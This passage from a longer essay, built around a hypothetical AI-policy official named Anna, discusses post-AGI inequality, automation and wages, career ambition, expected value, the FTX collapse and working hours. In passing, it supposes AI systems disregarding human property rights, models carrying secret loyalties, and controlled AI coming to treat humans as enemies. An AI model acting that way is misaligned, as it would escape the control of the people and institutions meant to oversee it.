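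Governments and companies would also have less reason to look after people. Since the Industrial Revolution, a strong state has needed skilled workers, prosperous customers and scientists with some freedom to think. It has also depended on workers who can strike and soldiers who can refuse orders. If AI ran the economy and the army, a government could neglect its citizens without becoming weaker, and rivalry with other states would push it to spend on AI instead of schools. Many readers thought *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* was about personal savings or the gap between rich and poor, so Laine later added a note saying that his main point was this weaker incentive to look after people. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) expanded the argument into a series of essays.

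Social position could become locked in, with those who were rich when AI took over the work staying rich, along with their heirs. Laine doubts that politics would undo this, because large falls in inequality have historically followed wars, revolutions, plagues and the collapse of states. In his best case, the world resembles a richer and more unequal Norway, with AI in place of oil. Everyone lives well, but a person is important only because, say, an uncle once worked at OpenAI. In a worse case, a permanent aristocracy has almost unlimited power.

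One of these predictions could turn out true and another false. A country could pay all its citizens a generous income even if nobody born without capital could change much there.

### Would capital take nearly all the income?

Economists have since argued about how unequal such a world would become. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published by Trammell and Patel in December 2025, begins by explaining why saving by the rich has not made inequality grow forever. As the rich accumulate equipment, each new piece earns less, and the workers who use it become more valuable. A worker with two hands, for example, gains little from a third hammer. Robots that can work without people would remove this limit on inequality.

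Suppose two people have equal fortunes that earn 30% a year, and one reinvests 90% of the earnings while the other reinvests half. The bigger saver is about seven times as rich after 20 years and about 53 times as rich after 40, and the other would have no wages to help them catch up.

Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. They suggest that after full automation the income figure might settle at around 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national income figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Poor countries would suffer too, because they have grown quickly by combining imported machines with underused local workers.

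In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) replies that workers' share of income would fall to zero only under extreme conditions. Either machines would have to substitute perfectly for people in every task, or capital would have to keep earning more than savers require, however much of it existed. But land could run short, and investors need a higher return to cover their losses when fast progress makes their machines obsolete. Capital's share might therefore rise from 30–40% of income to 70% and stop there. As long as workers still contribute, a tax on capital can hurt them by leaving them less equipment to work with.

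Another reply is that people will always want some things from other people. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, described an experiment to Patel in which people paid much more for a one-off art print if a human had made it. When the print was one of 500, the price of the human-made version fell a lot, while the price of the AI version stayed the same. Imas thinks buyers valued a connection with the artist. The same could hold for ordinary jobs. A doctor might leave the paperwork to AI but still deliver the diagnosis, if patients would pay more to hear it from a person. Nobody has collected data on how many jobs are like this, so Imas makes no prediction.

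Trammell gives a mathematical version of this case in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Let K be the quantity of machine-made goods that each person has, and L the quantity of human services. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)

Machines can provide up to 10 units and people only one. But there are only so many people, so L stays fixed while K grows, and eventually another robot is worth almost nothing compared with another concert. If L is 1 and prices reflect what an extra unit is worth, the share of spending that goes to human work is:

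| Machine-made goods (K) | Share spent on human work |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

Trammell doesn't expect this, because that outcome assumes nobody invents new things for machines to make. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and tents and would spend the rest of their money on singers, without foreseeing cars and phones. To allow for new goods, Trammell replaces the machine part of the formula with N(1 − e^(−K/N)), where N rises as new goods appear. If N grows as fast as K, human work's share of spending falls from 9% when both are 10 to 1% when both are 100.

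He adds that human services take up the customer's time. Most people wouldn't choose a slow, bumpy horse over a car even if the horse were free, and a human concert may have to compete with much better entertainment. This argument seems more persuasive for taxi rides than for friendship or care, where time with a person is much of what people want.

Workers could still earn high wages if their share of income were small. If the economy grew a hundredfold while workers' share fell from 60% to 3%, total wages would be five times as high as now, and income from capital over 240 times as high. Whether that is a disaster depends on whether someone cares about living standards or about having a say in what society does.

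### Would the owners share, and would they still own anything?

Laine accepts that a very rich economy could end poverty cheaply. He calculates that if American billionaires' wealth doubled 16 times and they gave 1% of it to people abroad, the gift would equal about $500,000 for every person on Earth. At one doubling every six months, that would take eight years.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks it fairly likely that governments would go further and tax the largest fortunes. Voters may oppose wealth taxes while the economy needs entrepreneurs, but they may be less willing to exempt immortal billionaires who do no work. Trammell and Patel agree that redistribution would get easier in one way, because large incomes would no longer be needed to reward effort.

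Higher returns would also make capital harder to tax, because owners could shift it abroad faster. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one of them raises its taxes. If the investor puts all new earnings into the other, the low-tax country will have twice as much of the capital after about eight years at a 5% return, or about seven months at a 100% return. A tax that one country can sustain alone today might therefore need a global agreement.

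The form of redistribution also matters. Imas worries that people living on a monthly payment from the state would be at the mercy of whoever controls it. Giving everyone shares in companies would make them owners, but somebody would have to choose the companies, and the chosen companies might fail.

All these plans need governments that still answer to their citizens. Trammell and Patel argue that people can have power because they can cause damage, even if the economy doesn't need them. They mention the worry that AI will help more people engineer biological weapons, and hope that society can find a milder way to spread power. This is a weak basis for democracy, and Laine's worry about what happens when citizens are no longer useful is still a strong one.

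*On Owning Galaxies* argues that today's owners probably wouldn't keep their wealth. Property rights last only while someone powerful enough enforces them, and the Aztecs' legal claim to their gold didn't stop the Spanish from taking it. A superintelligent system with its own goals would have no reason to honour share certificates. One that cared about everybody might see no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it was built. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) similarly argues that owning a competitive AI economy at the start probably wouldn't be enough, by default, to let people live off it.

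In the comments, Alexander describes a case in which money survives. AI systems might keep following the rules their developers gave them, including rules to obey the law, and the transition might be too fast for anyone to replace the economic system. This could happen only if companies solve the problem of keeping superintelligent systems obedient. Anyone saving for life after full automation is relying on companies to solve that problem, as well as on the stock market.

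### Why wages could rise first

Full automation may be far off, and AI that does only part of a job can raise the pay of the people who do the rest. 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI* gives the example of bank tellers. As cash machines spread in the United States, the average branch went from 21 tellers to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, exceeding the 62% increase needed to keep the total number of tellers the same. Tellers spent less time counting money and more time talking to customers. Their numbers peaked in 2008 and then fell as customers moved online, though that year's financial crisis probably contributed.

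Radiologists may be at an earlier point on the same curve. People have long predicted that AI would replace them, but in May 2026 Todd told Qureshi that their employment was up and that average pay in the United States was around $500,000. Only about a third of their time goes on analysing images. If AI doubles the speed of that third, a radiologist can handle

1 ÷ (2/3 + 1/6) = 1.2

times as many patients. Even if AI made the analysis instant, the figure would be only 1.5. Hospitals will need fewer radiologists if the number of scans stays the same, and more if cheaper scans lead doctors to order over 50% more of them.

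Epoch AI has modelled what happens when this process spreads through the whole economy. According to 80,000 Hours, wages in the model rise about tenfold under its default assumptions, because the tasks that still need people limit how much the economy can produce. Wages then collapse in the late 2030s, when AI takes over the last of those tasks. If 1% of tasks always need a human, wages keep rising.

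This small difference matters so much because everybody can move into the remaining 1% of tasks. If making something once took 100 hours of human work and now takes one, the same workforce can help make a hundred times as much, and nothing can be finished without them. But a law that reserves 1% of tasks for people would be hard to keep. 80,000 Hours points out that if AI judges were fairer, faster and almost free, society might not tolerate the delays that human judges caused.

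### Which skills gain value?

Todd expects partial automation to come first even if full automation follows, so his advice is to learn what will be most valuable in between. He looks for skills that meet at least two of these conditions, and ideally all four:

- AI finds them hard, because there is little training data, success takes years to judge, or people want a human to do the job.
- They become more useful as AI improves, like the ability to direct and check a team of AI workers.
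- They produce something people would buy much more of if it were cheaper. Nobody files a second tax return because the first was cheap, but people take more taxi rides when prices fall.
- Other people can't learn them quickly, since newcomers would otherwise bring wages back down.

Management and knowing how to get a policy through government do well by these tests. Routine writing, translation and standard analysis do badly. Coding is uncertain, although spending a month or two learning it may be worth more than before. The article is from 2025, and some of its claims about what AI can't do are already outdated, so the four conditions are more useful than the list of skills.

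80,000 Hours expects governments to need fewer people to write research briefs but still to need people who know whom to persuade. Anna's job involves both kinds of work, but if she spends two years summarising reports, she will be practising what AI does best.

Some people conclude that students should learn a trade, because robots still lag behind AI that does computer work. Todd disagrees, at least for a student who could become a consultant, because office jobs start out paying so much more. Suppose a consultant earns $100,000 and a plumber $60,000, and the consultant's pay falls by 3% a year while the plumber's rises by 3%. The plumber has the higher salary after about nine years, and has earned as much in total after about 18. If the changes are 10% a year, the plumber has the higher salary within three years. Todd's argument depends on wages changing slowly and on the student getting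 an office job. He suggests looking for office work that involves more management, social skills or messy problems. He thinks the case for a trade is stronger than it used to be for someone who was already undecided between a trade and college.

The employment data do not yet show a collapse in office work. In June 2026, Imas told Patel that any effect of AI was hard to see in the latest report from Yale's Budget Lab, even among software engineers. Jobs for junior developers were growing a little more slowly than their earlier trend, while demand for senior developers had, if anything, risen. This is weak evidence for the prediction that entry-level jobs will suffer first. 80,000 Hours reported sharp declines in employment among secretaries, call-centre workers and animators, though these may partly continue older trends. The number of data scientists grew from about 192,000 to 233,000 in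 a year, although AI is good at much of what they do. These data are a poor guide to how AI systems released since then will affect hiring.

### Get rich, do something ambitious, or keep society open

People respond to Laine's argument in three ways. Some try to build up capital while they still can, some attempt something ambitious while human effort counts, and others try to stop a ruling class from becoming permanent.

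Trammell and Patel recommend that people who care about their share of future wealth start accumulating it as early as possible, join or found private AI companies, and invest with unusual risk, though they warn that most people who do so will go bust. Someone who wants security should do almost the opposite. An investment with a 5% chance of growing a hundredfold and a 95% chance of becoming worthless returns five times the money on average, but it leaves 19 people in 20 with nothing if they lose their jobs.

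A huge fortune might also add little to its owner's life. World wealth is about $500 trillion, so someone with $1 million has two billionths of it. If people eventually divided the galaxy's 400 billion stars in proportion to wealth, that person would get 800 stars, and someone with $100,000 would get 80. One of Laine's readers argues that the difference between a nice house and a cheap flat today matters much more to a person than the difference between a whole planet and half of one. Another replies that money might buy a longer life. People who want to help others on a very large scale could also use the extra stars.

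In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander makes fun of the race to get rich. He thinks that only a narrow range of futures end with a few owners in control, and that even in those, the owners' charity would make everyone else rich. The second claim relies heavily on the generosity of people who would no longer need anybody's goodwill. He also argues that the last chance to get rich is the last chance to change the world, because anyone able to change the world could get someone to pay for it. This is true of some founders, but Anna's clause on secret loyalties could protect millions of people without raising her salary.

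Laine wants people to choose ambition. He writes that he would be sad if a reader took a job in quantitative finance because of his essay, and slightly sad if someone gave up an ambitious project for a safe, well-paid job at Anthropic. He also wants to preserve a society in which newcomers can still challenge those at the top, but says he doesn't know how. These aims can conflict, since an ambitious founder may succeed by automating the entry-level office jobs where other newcomers would have started.

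Keeping society open can also conflict with getting rich, since campaigners for capital taxes are trying to shrink the fortunes that others are building. Alexander suggests practical ways to keep society open, such as holding AI companies to structures that give the public most of the profits, and having the government check whether the written rules for AI models require them to obey the company or the government when the two disagree. An office like Anna's could do that check now. Obedience to the government protects citizens only while the government is democratic, so a rule requiring it would need to limit what officials can order.

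Moderate savings fit with all three aims. *Keeping Capital is the Challenge* warns that people could lose control of their investments, which is a reason not to give up everything else to save. But savings are useful if AI displaces people slowly. Imas told Patel that machines gradually replaced telephone operators from about 1920 to 1940, and that many operators ended up in worse-paid work. He fears a repeat, because governments respond quickly to a sudden rise in unemployment but can ignore a slow loss of good jobs.

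Six months of living expenses in a savings account would probably be more useful to Anna than a small investment in an AI start-up. With that money, she could leave the government job if it turned out to be mostly booking meeting rooms, or take three months to try something harder.

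## Should people aim higher because more is at stake?

With six months of savings, Anna could leave the office and try to found an independent institute that tests AI models for several governments. The institute could affect the rules of many countries, while her clauses affect those of only one, but most attempts to found something like it would fail.

MacAskill said in an interview that people systematically aren't ambitious enough, and that their ambition should match the scale of the problems they face. A career adviser at 80,000 Hours, writing in a personal capacity, discussed the remark in a 2026 essay. In about 500 calls over a year, people had mostly asked the adviser how good they needed to get and how many hours of practice it would take. The adviser replies that few people have seen how driven top performers are, and that most top performers apply their drive to things that hardly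 matter. For example, one champion ate 83 hot dogs in ten minutes. By contrast, the plant scientist Norman Borlaug developed disease-resistant wheat that saved tens to hundreds of millions of people from famine. The adviser wants people who care about large problems to have some of top performers' drive, and thinks those who work on AI are obliged to, because so few people have any influence over how the technology develops.

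### What the size of a problem can justify

The argument has two stated premises. Problems such as AI risk are enormous, and a person's ambition should match the size of the problem. The second is much less obvious than the first. For someone trying to prevent a catastrophe, the expected value of an aim is

value of avoiding the catastrophe × how much the aim lowers its probability

Anna's clause lowered the probability of catastrophe by six in a million, on her invented figures. Suppose a successful institute would lower it by 400 in a million. If she has a 1% chance of success, the institute's expected reduction is four in a million, less than the clause's. If she has a 3% chance, it is 12 in a million, more than the clause's. The ranking is the same whether 8 billion lives or 10¹⁶ are at stake, because the number of lives multiplies both options equally. So the argument for aiming higher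 also depends on the premise that a person's own marginal effect grows with the size of the aim.

The size of the problem does matter when Anna weighs the extra benefit against what she would give up, such as her savings and time, which is the same whatever the problem's size. If the institute has a 3% chance of success, it lowers the risk by six in a million more than the clause does. That is 48,000 lives if the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, and about a twentieth of a life if it would kill a town of 8,000. She could reasonably spend her savings in the first case and keep them in the second.

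Large problems also leave more for an ambitious person to achieve. Someone who wants to repair a village's only broken bridge gains little by raising ten times the money needed, whereas preparing for pandemics could use billions of dollars. This makes the missing premise more plausible for AI than for the bridge, but Anna still has to be capable of achieving more. The premise doesn't follow from the fact that a few people produce most of a field's achievements, because that fact describes differences between people, and Anna wants to know what would happen if the same person aimed higher.

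### The case for long shots

The best-known argument for aiming high is 80,000 Hours' *Be more ambitious*, which Todd published in November 2021 and the organisation has since revised. It starts by distinguishing personal gain from doing good for others. Most people would prefer a certain $10 million to a 20% chance of $100 million. If every doubling of wealth adds equally to a person's well-being, someone who starts with $100,000 gains 6.7 doublings from the certain $10 million and an average of only 2.0 from the gamble. But someone who intends to give the money away would donate twice as much on average by taking the gamble. If each further life saved matters as much as the first, altruists should accept risks that would be foolish in their private lives.

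Suppose Anna can choose between one unit of good for certain and a 10% chance of 100 units. The long shot is worth

0.10 × 100 = 10

units on average, ten times as much as the safe option, although it achieves nothing nine times in ten.

Now add a chance q that the project does serious harm, of size H. The long shot is better only if

10 − qH > 1

so qH has to stay below 9. If the harm would be as large as the success, 100 units, the answer reverses once its probability passes 9%. If it would be ten times as large, a probability of 0.9% is enough. 80,000 Hours therefore advises people to eliminate or change any option that might do great harm, and only then to compare the best outcomes of what is left.

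Anna's estimate of a 10% chance of success matters just as much. More than 75% of basketball players in the top division of American college sport expected to turn professional, and about 2% did. If Anna overestimates her chances by the same factor of 37, the long shot is worth 0.27 units and she should take the safe option. Without any risk of harm, the two options are worth the same when her true chance of success is 1%.

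80,000 Hours gives other reasons to think long shots are often underrated. Someone who tries an ambitious path and fails can usually go back to something else, but people who could have succeeded won't find out if they never try. Long shots may also attract less competition, since many institutions that try to do good punish failure more than they reward success. An official who funds five projects, each with a 10% chance of a huge success, has a 59% chance of seeing all five fail, and may well be fired even though the decisions were good.

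In one study, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute seemed to get better results from medical research than the US National Institutes of Health, which tolerates less risk. But the institute funds scientists who have already done outstanding work, so the result is weak evidence that an untested graduate should take similar risks.

### Where tolerance of risk should stop

The returns on money given to good causes also diminish, but more slowly than the returns on money spent on oneself. 80,000 Hours thinks it reasonable to give up a guaranteed $2 million in donations for a 20% chance of $20 million, but doubts that anyone should give up a guaranteed $2 billion for a 20% chance of $10 billion. The expected amount in the second gamble is also $2 billion, so any diminishing returns make the gamble worse than the guaranteed money. Even a 20% chance of $20 billion would be worth taking only if $20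 billion did over five times as much good as $2 billion. Small donors don't face this problem, because an extra $18 million hardly changes the total that a cause receives.

It also matters whether everyone is making the same bet. If 1,000 people each have an independent 10% chance of success, about 100 will succeed, and almost certainly at least 70. If all 1,000 depend on the price of one company's shares, there may be a 90% chance that nobody succeeds.

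In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Ambition and expected value at extremes* (2022), Habiba Islam, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, made a similar case for ambition to the host, Spencer Greenberg. He asked whether she would also recommend trying to build a time machine, given how many disasters it could prevent. She didn't want to go that far and suggested ignoring expected value below some very small probability, though she admitted the cut-off would be almost arbitrary. Greenberg was comfortable using expected value when the chance of success is at least about 1% and the person gets several attempts. Anna's attempt to found an institute in her twenties would meet both conditions if she has honestly estimated her chance of success at 3% and could find another job afterwards.

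### Are drive and large goals what people lack?

Several readers of the adviser's essay agreed with its title but disliked its heroes. Its heroes include Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who berates employees and shouted at his biographer for asking about the dangers of AI. They also include the US president Lyndon Johnson, whose career the essay describes as one of manipulation and deceit as well as extraordinary effort. One commenter objected that such behaviour destroys the trust people need to solve large problems together, and that trust, coordination and good institutions are scarcer than individual intensity.

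The adviser largely agreed. The essay had already warned against copying Huang's temper, and the adviser added that aiming high should include judgement and cooperation. But people outside effective altruism would have paid much less attention to an essay about Fred Hollows, whose work enabled millions of cataract operations, or Viktor Zhdanov, who drove the campaign to eradicate smallpox. That explains the choice of examples, though it doesn't make them better evidence. Nvidia had 35 competitors before it was founded, came close to failing three times, and was once weeks from being unable to pay its staff. If the founders of the other 35 companies were as driven as Huang, drive doesn't explain why he did better. The essay says that for every Huang there are a thousand founders who failed. At those odds, the risk is worth taking only if success is worth over a thousand times as much as the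 safe alternative.

The same commenter thought judgement even more undersupplied than ambition, above all in work on the long-term future, where it is hard to tell good projects from harmful ones. Suppose Anna's proposals do one unit of good when she is right and one unit of harm when she is wrong, and she is right 60% of the time. Her average result is

0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2

If she works on proposals twice as large, it rises to 0.4. If she keeps them the same size but learns to be right 80% of the time, it rises to 0.6. If she is right less than half the time, working on larger proposals makes the expected outcome worse.

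Other readers doubted that ambition has such large effects. One pointed out that a person on $150,000 a year is unlikely to reach $600,000 by working longer or negotiating harder, and might have a better chance by choosing a better specialism. The same reader doubted that someone with a decent job could expect to donate ten times as much by founding a company. Another had watched funding and praise draw ambitious friends away from their original goals and towards whatever was growing. Some set out to work on ageing and ended up automating laboratories, while others meant to make systems of many AI agents safe and instead founded a company selling them.

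These objections don't refute all of the essay. Someone with good judgement who does small things out of habit should probably try larger ones, and 80,000 Hours believes underconfidence is the more common mistake among people who want to do good. But advisers hear from people who ask for advice, who may lack confidence more often than people about to do something reckless.

### "Judicious ambition" and the collapse of FTX

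In 2021 Todd's essay had a living example in Sam Bankman-Fried, who had taken up earning to give after meeting effective altruists as a student. He had founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was probably the richest person under 30 in the world. He intended to give away nearly all of his fortune.

MacAskill (2022), in *Effective altruism and the current funding situation*, put Bankman-Fried's fortune at $24 billion and asked how the movement should respond to so much money. He warned that the movement could fail by wasting money or pursuing harmful projects, or by thinking too small. He recommended "judicious ambition", meaning attempting very large things while taking care to limit the risks. This could involve moving slowly, since someone who wants to build something enormous might have to stay small and test ideas for years.

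MacAskill thought people were more likely to fail by not doing something worthwhile than by making mistakes. Critics attack organisations that make mistakes, but not people who fail to found organisations that should exist. To show why funders should try more things, he imagined a funder that makes 100 grants of $100,000, 99 of which achieve nothing. The other reveals a project that can absorb $100 million and do 20% more good per dollar than the funder's next best option. The funder has paid $10 million for a gain worth $20 million. The example leaves out harm, though. If one of the 99 failures did more than $10 million worth of damage, the funder would have done better to make no grants.

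Elsewhere in the essay, MacAskill wrote that a company that fails can only go bankrupt, whereas a project meant to do good can cause harm that is "basically unbounded". If ten groups could each publish a dangerous finding and nine decide against it, the tenth can still publish. But if each group can veto a project, the most pessimistic one decides for everyone. MacAskill recommended following the middle view among the groups, and thought effective altruists were, if anything, too cautious.

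FTX collapsed six months later, with billions of dollars of its customers' money missing, and in 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The damage extended to people who had no part in the fraud. Carmichael (2023), in *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried*, quotes The Economist's judgement that effective altruism had lost its richest backer and that its reputation had suffered by association. An estimate of the harm an ambitious project could do should therefore include the harm to everyone else working on the same cause.

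There were warnings about Bankman-Fried in early 2018, when a group of people left his trading firm, Alameda Research, after a dispute over how he ran it. MacAskill (2024), in *Personal reflections on FTX*, recalls that they described him as reckless and said he wanted to double down when he could have accepted a lower return. They expected the firm to fail. When it and FTX made billions instead, many of them concluded that they had been wrong or that he had matured, and some traded on FTX themselves. But this success was poor evidence that the risks had been sensible, because a reckless person who has been lucky so far looks the same as a skilled one.

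Bankman-Fried's stated views on risk were also unusual. According to Todd's *My updates after FTX* (2023), he was the only person Todd knew who would happily go on taking gambles of the kind in the St Petersburg paradox, a puzzle in which expected value seems to justify staking any amount. Suppose each bet has a 51% chance of doubling everything and a 49% chance of losing it all. Every bet raises the expected total by 2%, and ten in a row raise it by 22%. But the chance of having anything left after ten is

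0.51¹⁰ = 0.12%

Todd blames the FTX fraud less on attitudes to risk than on a personality that combines overconfidence, large plans and a willingness to break important norms, and on the lack of anyone who could stop it. He thinks the fraud was a bad bet even by the founders' own standards, because investigators were likely to uncover it and the damage would be huge. He had been moving towards a philosophy of "super high ambition" because FTX seemed to prove it right, but he then moved back and said one example should never have persuaded him. He also became more sceptical of promoting plans to become a billionaire in order to donate.

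Todd kept a narrower version of his original claim. Someone who is a small part of the cause they support, and who can't do it great damage, can still nearly ignore risk and should still try paths that will probably fail. This seems right, and it applies to most people at the start of a career, but much less well to funders. Todd now assumes that over 1% of the people effective altruism attracts are dangerous, meaning capable, reckless and willing to deceive. Suppose a funder backs long shots worth ten units each on average, and one applicant in a hundred will do 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm per grant is also ten units, which cancels the benefit.

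80,000 Hours (2023) changed its advice in a similar direction. It still thought many people underrate ambition, but it gave more space to the dangers, toned down its language about maximising, and told readers not to do things that seem very wrong by ordinary standards for the sake of a greater good. It also took founding new projects off its list of priority careers, partly because there was less money for them and partly because so many people had recently started one.

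### Ambition as an invitation

The adviser's essay treats high aims as something that people who understand the danger owe to others. Ozy Brennan's *EA Definitions Series* proposes replacing that kind of guilt and obligation with ambition. Someone trying to finish a video game in ten minutes enjoys having a hard target. They know that most players happily take 50 hours, and they don't feel wicked for falling short of the record. Brennan thinks that successful effective altruists mostly relate to their work this way, with a cheerful dissatisfaction that makes them look for the next improvement. On this view, aiming higher is optional, and people can stop when they have gone as far as they want to.

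On this account, Anna does nothing wrong if she turns down the institute. Brennan also builds some judgement into the idea, because being good at pursuing goals includes noticing when an action would make everything worse and not taking it. But an invitation to do hard things doesn't settle which one she should do, since she could enjoy perfecting one clause as much as founding an organisation.

Elizabeth, in *Dear self we need to talk about ambition*, describes how the invitation to aim higher can go wrong. After she moved from a large technology company into circles where everyone urged her to think big, she chose goals that would impress other people, and achieved little. She suggests imagining a smaller version of the project. Feeling disappointed by it is a good sign, because it means the person wants the result. If failing at the smaller version seems more frightening than failing at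 the large one, they may never have taken the large one seriously. She also asks whether failure would teach anything, and whether precise criticism feels useful or threatening. These tests come from one person's experience, and she addresses them only to her younger self, but Anna loses nothing by trying them.

### Growing in steps

Elizabeth began her own projects by fixing small annoyances, such as trouser pockets too small for a phone, and worked up to larger problems as each fix gave her more energy. The more general advice is to pick a project slightly beyond one's present ability, finish it, and use the skills and confidence gained to attempt a bigger one. Balderson (2025), in *Calibrating Your Ambition*, likewise recommends goals that stretch people but suit their present circumstances, since aiming too high can lead to burnout and aiming too low to missed opportunities.

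Some effective altruists reply that aiming too low was among their worst mistakes, or that AI leaves no time for a slow build-up. Defenders of the stepwise approach answer that a lack of time favours big gambles only if the gambles work. Both sides have a point. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each success lets Anna run a project three times as large as the last, each step takes a year, and she has an 80% chance of succeeding at each. The institute is 81 times the size of her first project, so it is four steps away. Alternatively, she can attempt it directly, which takes two years and has a 10% chance of success.

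| Time available | In steps | Direct attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Two years: average size reached | 6.8 | 8.1 |
| Six years: chance of reaching the institute | 90% | 27% |

The direct attempt is slightly better if she has two years, but the steps are far better if she has six. If her chance of succeeding directly is only 5%, the steps are better in both cases. Someone without experience is more likely to have a 5% chance, or much less, and may not understand the project well enough to learn from its failure.

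Anna could start by persuading one other country's testing office to use the same procedure as hers. If the two offices can't agree on what counts as a secret loyalty, she will have learned with little effort that it's too soon to set up an institute serving ten governments.

Small steps also limit the harm that bad judgement can do, provided that somebody acts on the early signs. Bankman-Fried grew in steps too, from a trading firm to an exchange to one of the largest fortunes in the world. The 2018 dispute was an early failure that people should have learned from, but his next success led nearly everyone to disregard it. Before each larger project, Anna could give a colleague who has criticised her work the authority to stop it.

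## How hard should a person work, and how much can the stakes demand?

Anna could also try to do more good without a bigger project, by working longer hours in the job she has. If her clauses might help prevent a catastrophe, an evening off can seem hard to justify. A simple model shows how many hours the stakes could ask of her. Let h be the hours she works in a week and f(h) what she produces. Let S be the value of each unit she produces, and c(h) what the hours cost her in health, tiredness and time with other people. She chooses h to maximise

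S × f(h) − c(h)

An extra hour of work is worthwhile if what it produces, multiplied by the stakes S, outweighs what a person gives up to work it. As S grows, she should accept hours that produce less and less, so the best number of hours, h, moves towards the point where another hour produces nothing. It never passes that point, because she would then be giving up her evenings to produce less in total.

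### Where output stops rising

During the First World War, many British munitions workers spent more than 60 hours a week in the factory. *The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2014) reanalysed government investigators' records of hours and output for four groups of these workers, most of them women, with 122 weekly observations in total. Up to 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. After that each extra hour added less, and output peaked at about 63 hours. Workers produced about as much in 56 hours as in 70. Spreading the same weekly hours over seven days instead of six cut output by about 10%, so six eight-hour days produced slightly more than seven ten-hour days.

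On Pencavel's curve, the value of an extra hour falls in a straight line from full value at 49 hours to nothing at 63. Those last 14 hours therefore add only as much as seven ordinary ones. If every hour costs Anna the same, her best week is 63 hours minus 14 times the ratio of that cost to S:

| Value of an ordinary hour's work, relative to its personal cost | Best week (hours) | Output (in ordinary hours) |
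|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 56.0 | 54.3 |
| 10 times | 61.6 | 55.9 |
| 100 times | 62.9 | 56.0 |
| 1 million times | 63.0 | 56.0 |

The stakes are 500,000 times as large in the last row as in the first, but the work week is seven hours longer and output is about 3% higher.

The peak is uncertain. Other curves that Pencavel fitted put it at 64 or 67 hours, and few of the observed weeks were that long. He concludes more cautiously that output barely responds to hours above 60. The workers were also helping to fight a war, which may have kept them going when they were tired. People who fell ill dropped out of the data.

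*Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?* by soon.works compares Pencavel's results with those of Collewet and Sauermann's newer study of call-centre staff, which look different. When the same person worked a 1% longer day, they handled about 0.9% more calls, with no sign of a threshold. The two results are compatible, because working one extra hour in a day is much less of a strain than working a 60-hour week. Neither study assigned hours at random.

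Both studies measure output that is easy to count. A researcher may run out of good ideas after five hours and still answer email for another five, so her useful thinking could peak well before her total output does. Mistakes also matter more in research, because a flaw in a safety argument can mislead people for years, while a faulty shell can be rejected at inspection. Timing matters too in policy work, where two hours of answering a minister's questions the night before a decision may be worth more than the whole of the following week. We can't work out Anna's own peak from any of this, and some people can probably work much longer than others.

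Long weeks can also do damage that shows up later. Thomas Loveday, one of the wartime investigators, compared sickness rates across factories and concluded that long hours and Sunday work were very bad for health. Suppose Anna could work 49 hours a week indefinitely, and working 56 would raise her output by 11%. If burnout would cost her six months of work, the longer week is worse once her yearly risk of burnout exceeds 19%. If burnout would drive her out of a field where she would otherwise have spent ten years, the longer week is worse at a yearly risk of just over 2%.

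### The argument for trying less hard

In 2026, some effective altruists put forward an argument for trying less hard that doesn't depend on burnout:

1. People who try to improve the long-term future can't be sure whether their work helps or harms.
2. They therefore need good judgement to make sure that it does more good than harm in expectation.
3. Trying very hard makes judgement worse, because people bend the evidence to justify what they are already doing and have less time to question it.
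4. So, other things being equal, they should try less hard.

"Trying hard" here includes single-minded pursuit of a goal as well as long hours. The argument applies less to someone who hands out bed nets to save children now, because that person can be fairly sure the main effect is good. It applies fully to longtermists, who lack that confidence, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. The argument doesn't establish how much less they should try, and other reasons for working hard could outweigh it.

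The first premise is easy to support, since AI safety work could backfire in many ways:

- Rules that concentrate control over AI could help an authoritarian government, while rules that spread it could help terrorists. Either kind might raise the risk of war between major powers.
- Campaigns could turn AI safety into a partisan cause.
- Methods that keep AI systems obedient would also serve a person who wanted to seize power, and rule by that person might be worse than rule by AI.
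- AI systems may have interests that matter morally. If so, controlling them could harm them, and could give them a reason to treat humans as enemies.
- Weak research could convince companies that a dangerous system is safe.
- Safety research, training programmes and publicity can speed up AI. Concern about safety contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.
- As the field grows and becomes more professional, its members may become less honest with themselves and others.

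The list of possible harms is long enough to make high confidence look unreasonable, but it doesn't show that the harms are likely, and most of them have a matching benefit. For example, a campaign that might divide the parties might also get a good law passed.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, is less confident than most that AI safety work will help. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, Wiblin asked whether people in the field could be 60% sure that a well-chosen project would help, or only 51%. "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49," Karnofsky replied, referring to effects over billions of years. Successful alignment research, for example, might draw people away from another method that would have worked better. Safety researchers could even do harm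 by annoying the wrong person at the wrong time. When Wiblin suggested 60/40 for effects over the next few decades, Karnofsky agreed that those odds are more reasonable. He still thinks AI safety is a great cause to work in.

### How much judgement is worth

Suppose Anna's work does good with probability p and equally large harm otherwise. Its expected value is then proportional to

output × (2p − 1)

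At p = 0.55 the second factor is 0.10, and at 0.53 it is 0.06. If longer hours lower p from 0.55 to 0.53, she has to produce 0.10 ÷ 0.06 = 1.67 times as much, or 67% more, just to break even. The same two-point fall matters much less to someone who is surer of helping:

| p before | p after | Extra output needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 5% |
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 25% |
| 0.55 | 0.53 | 67% |
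| 0.53 | 0.51 | 200% |
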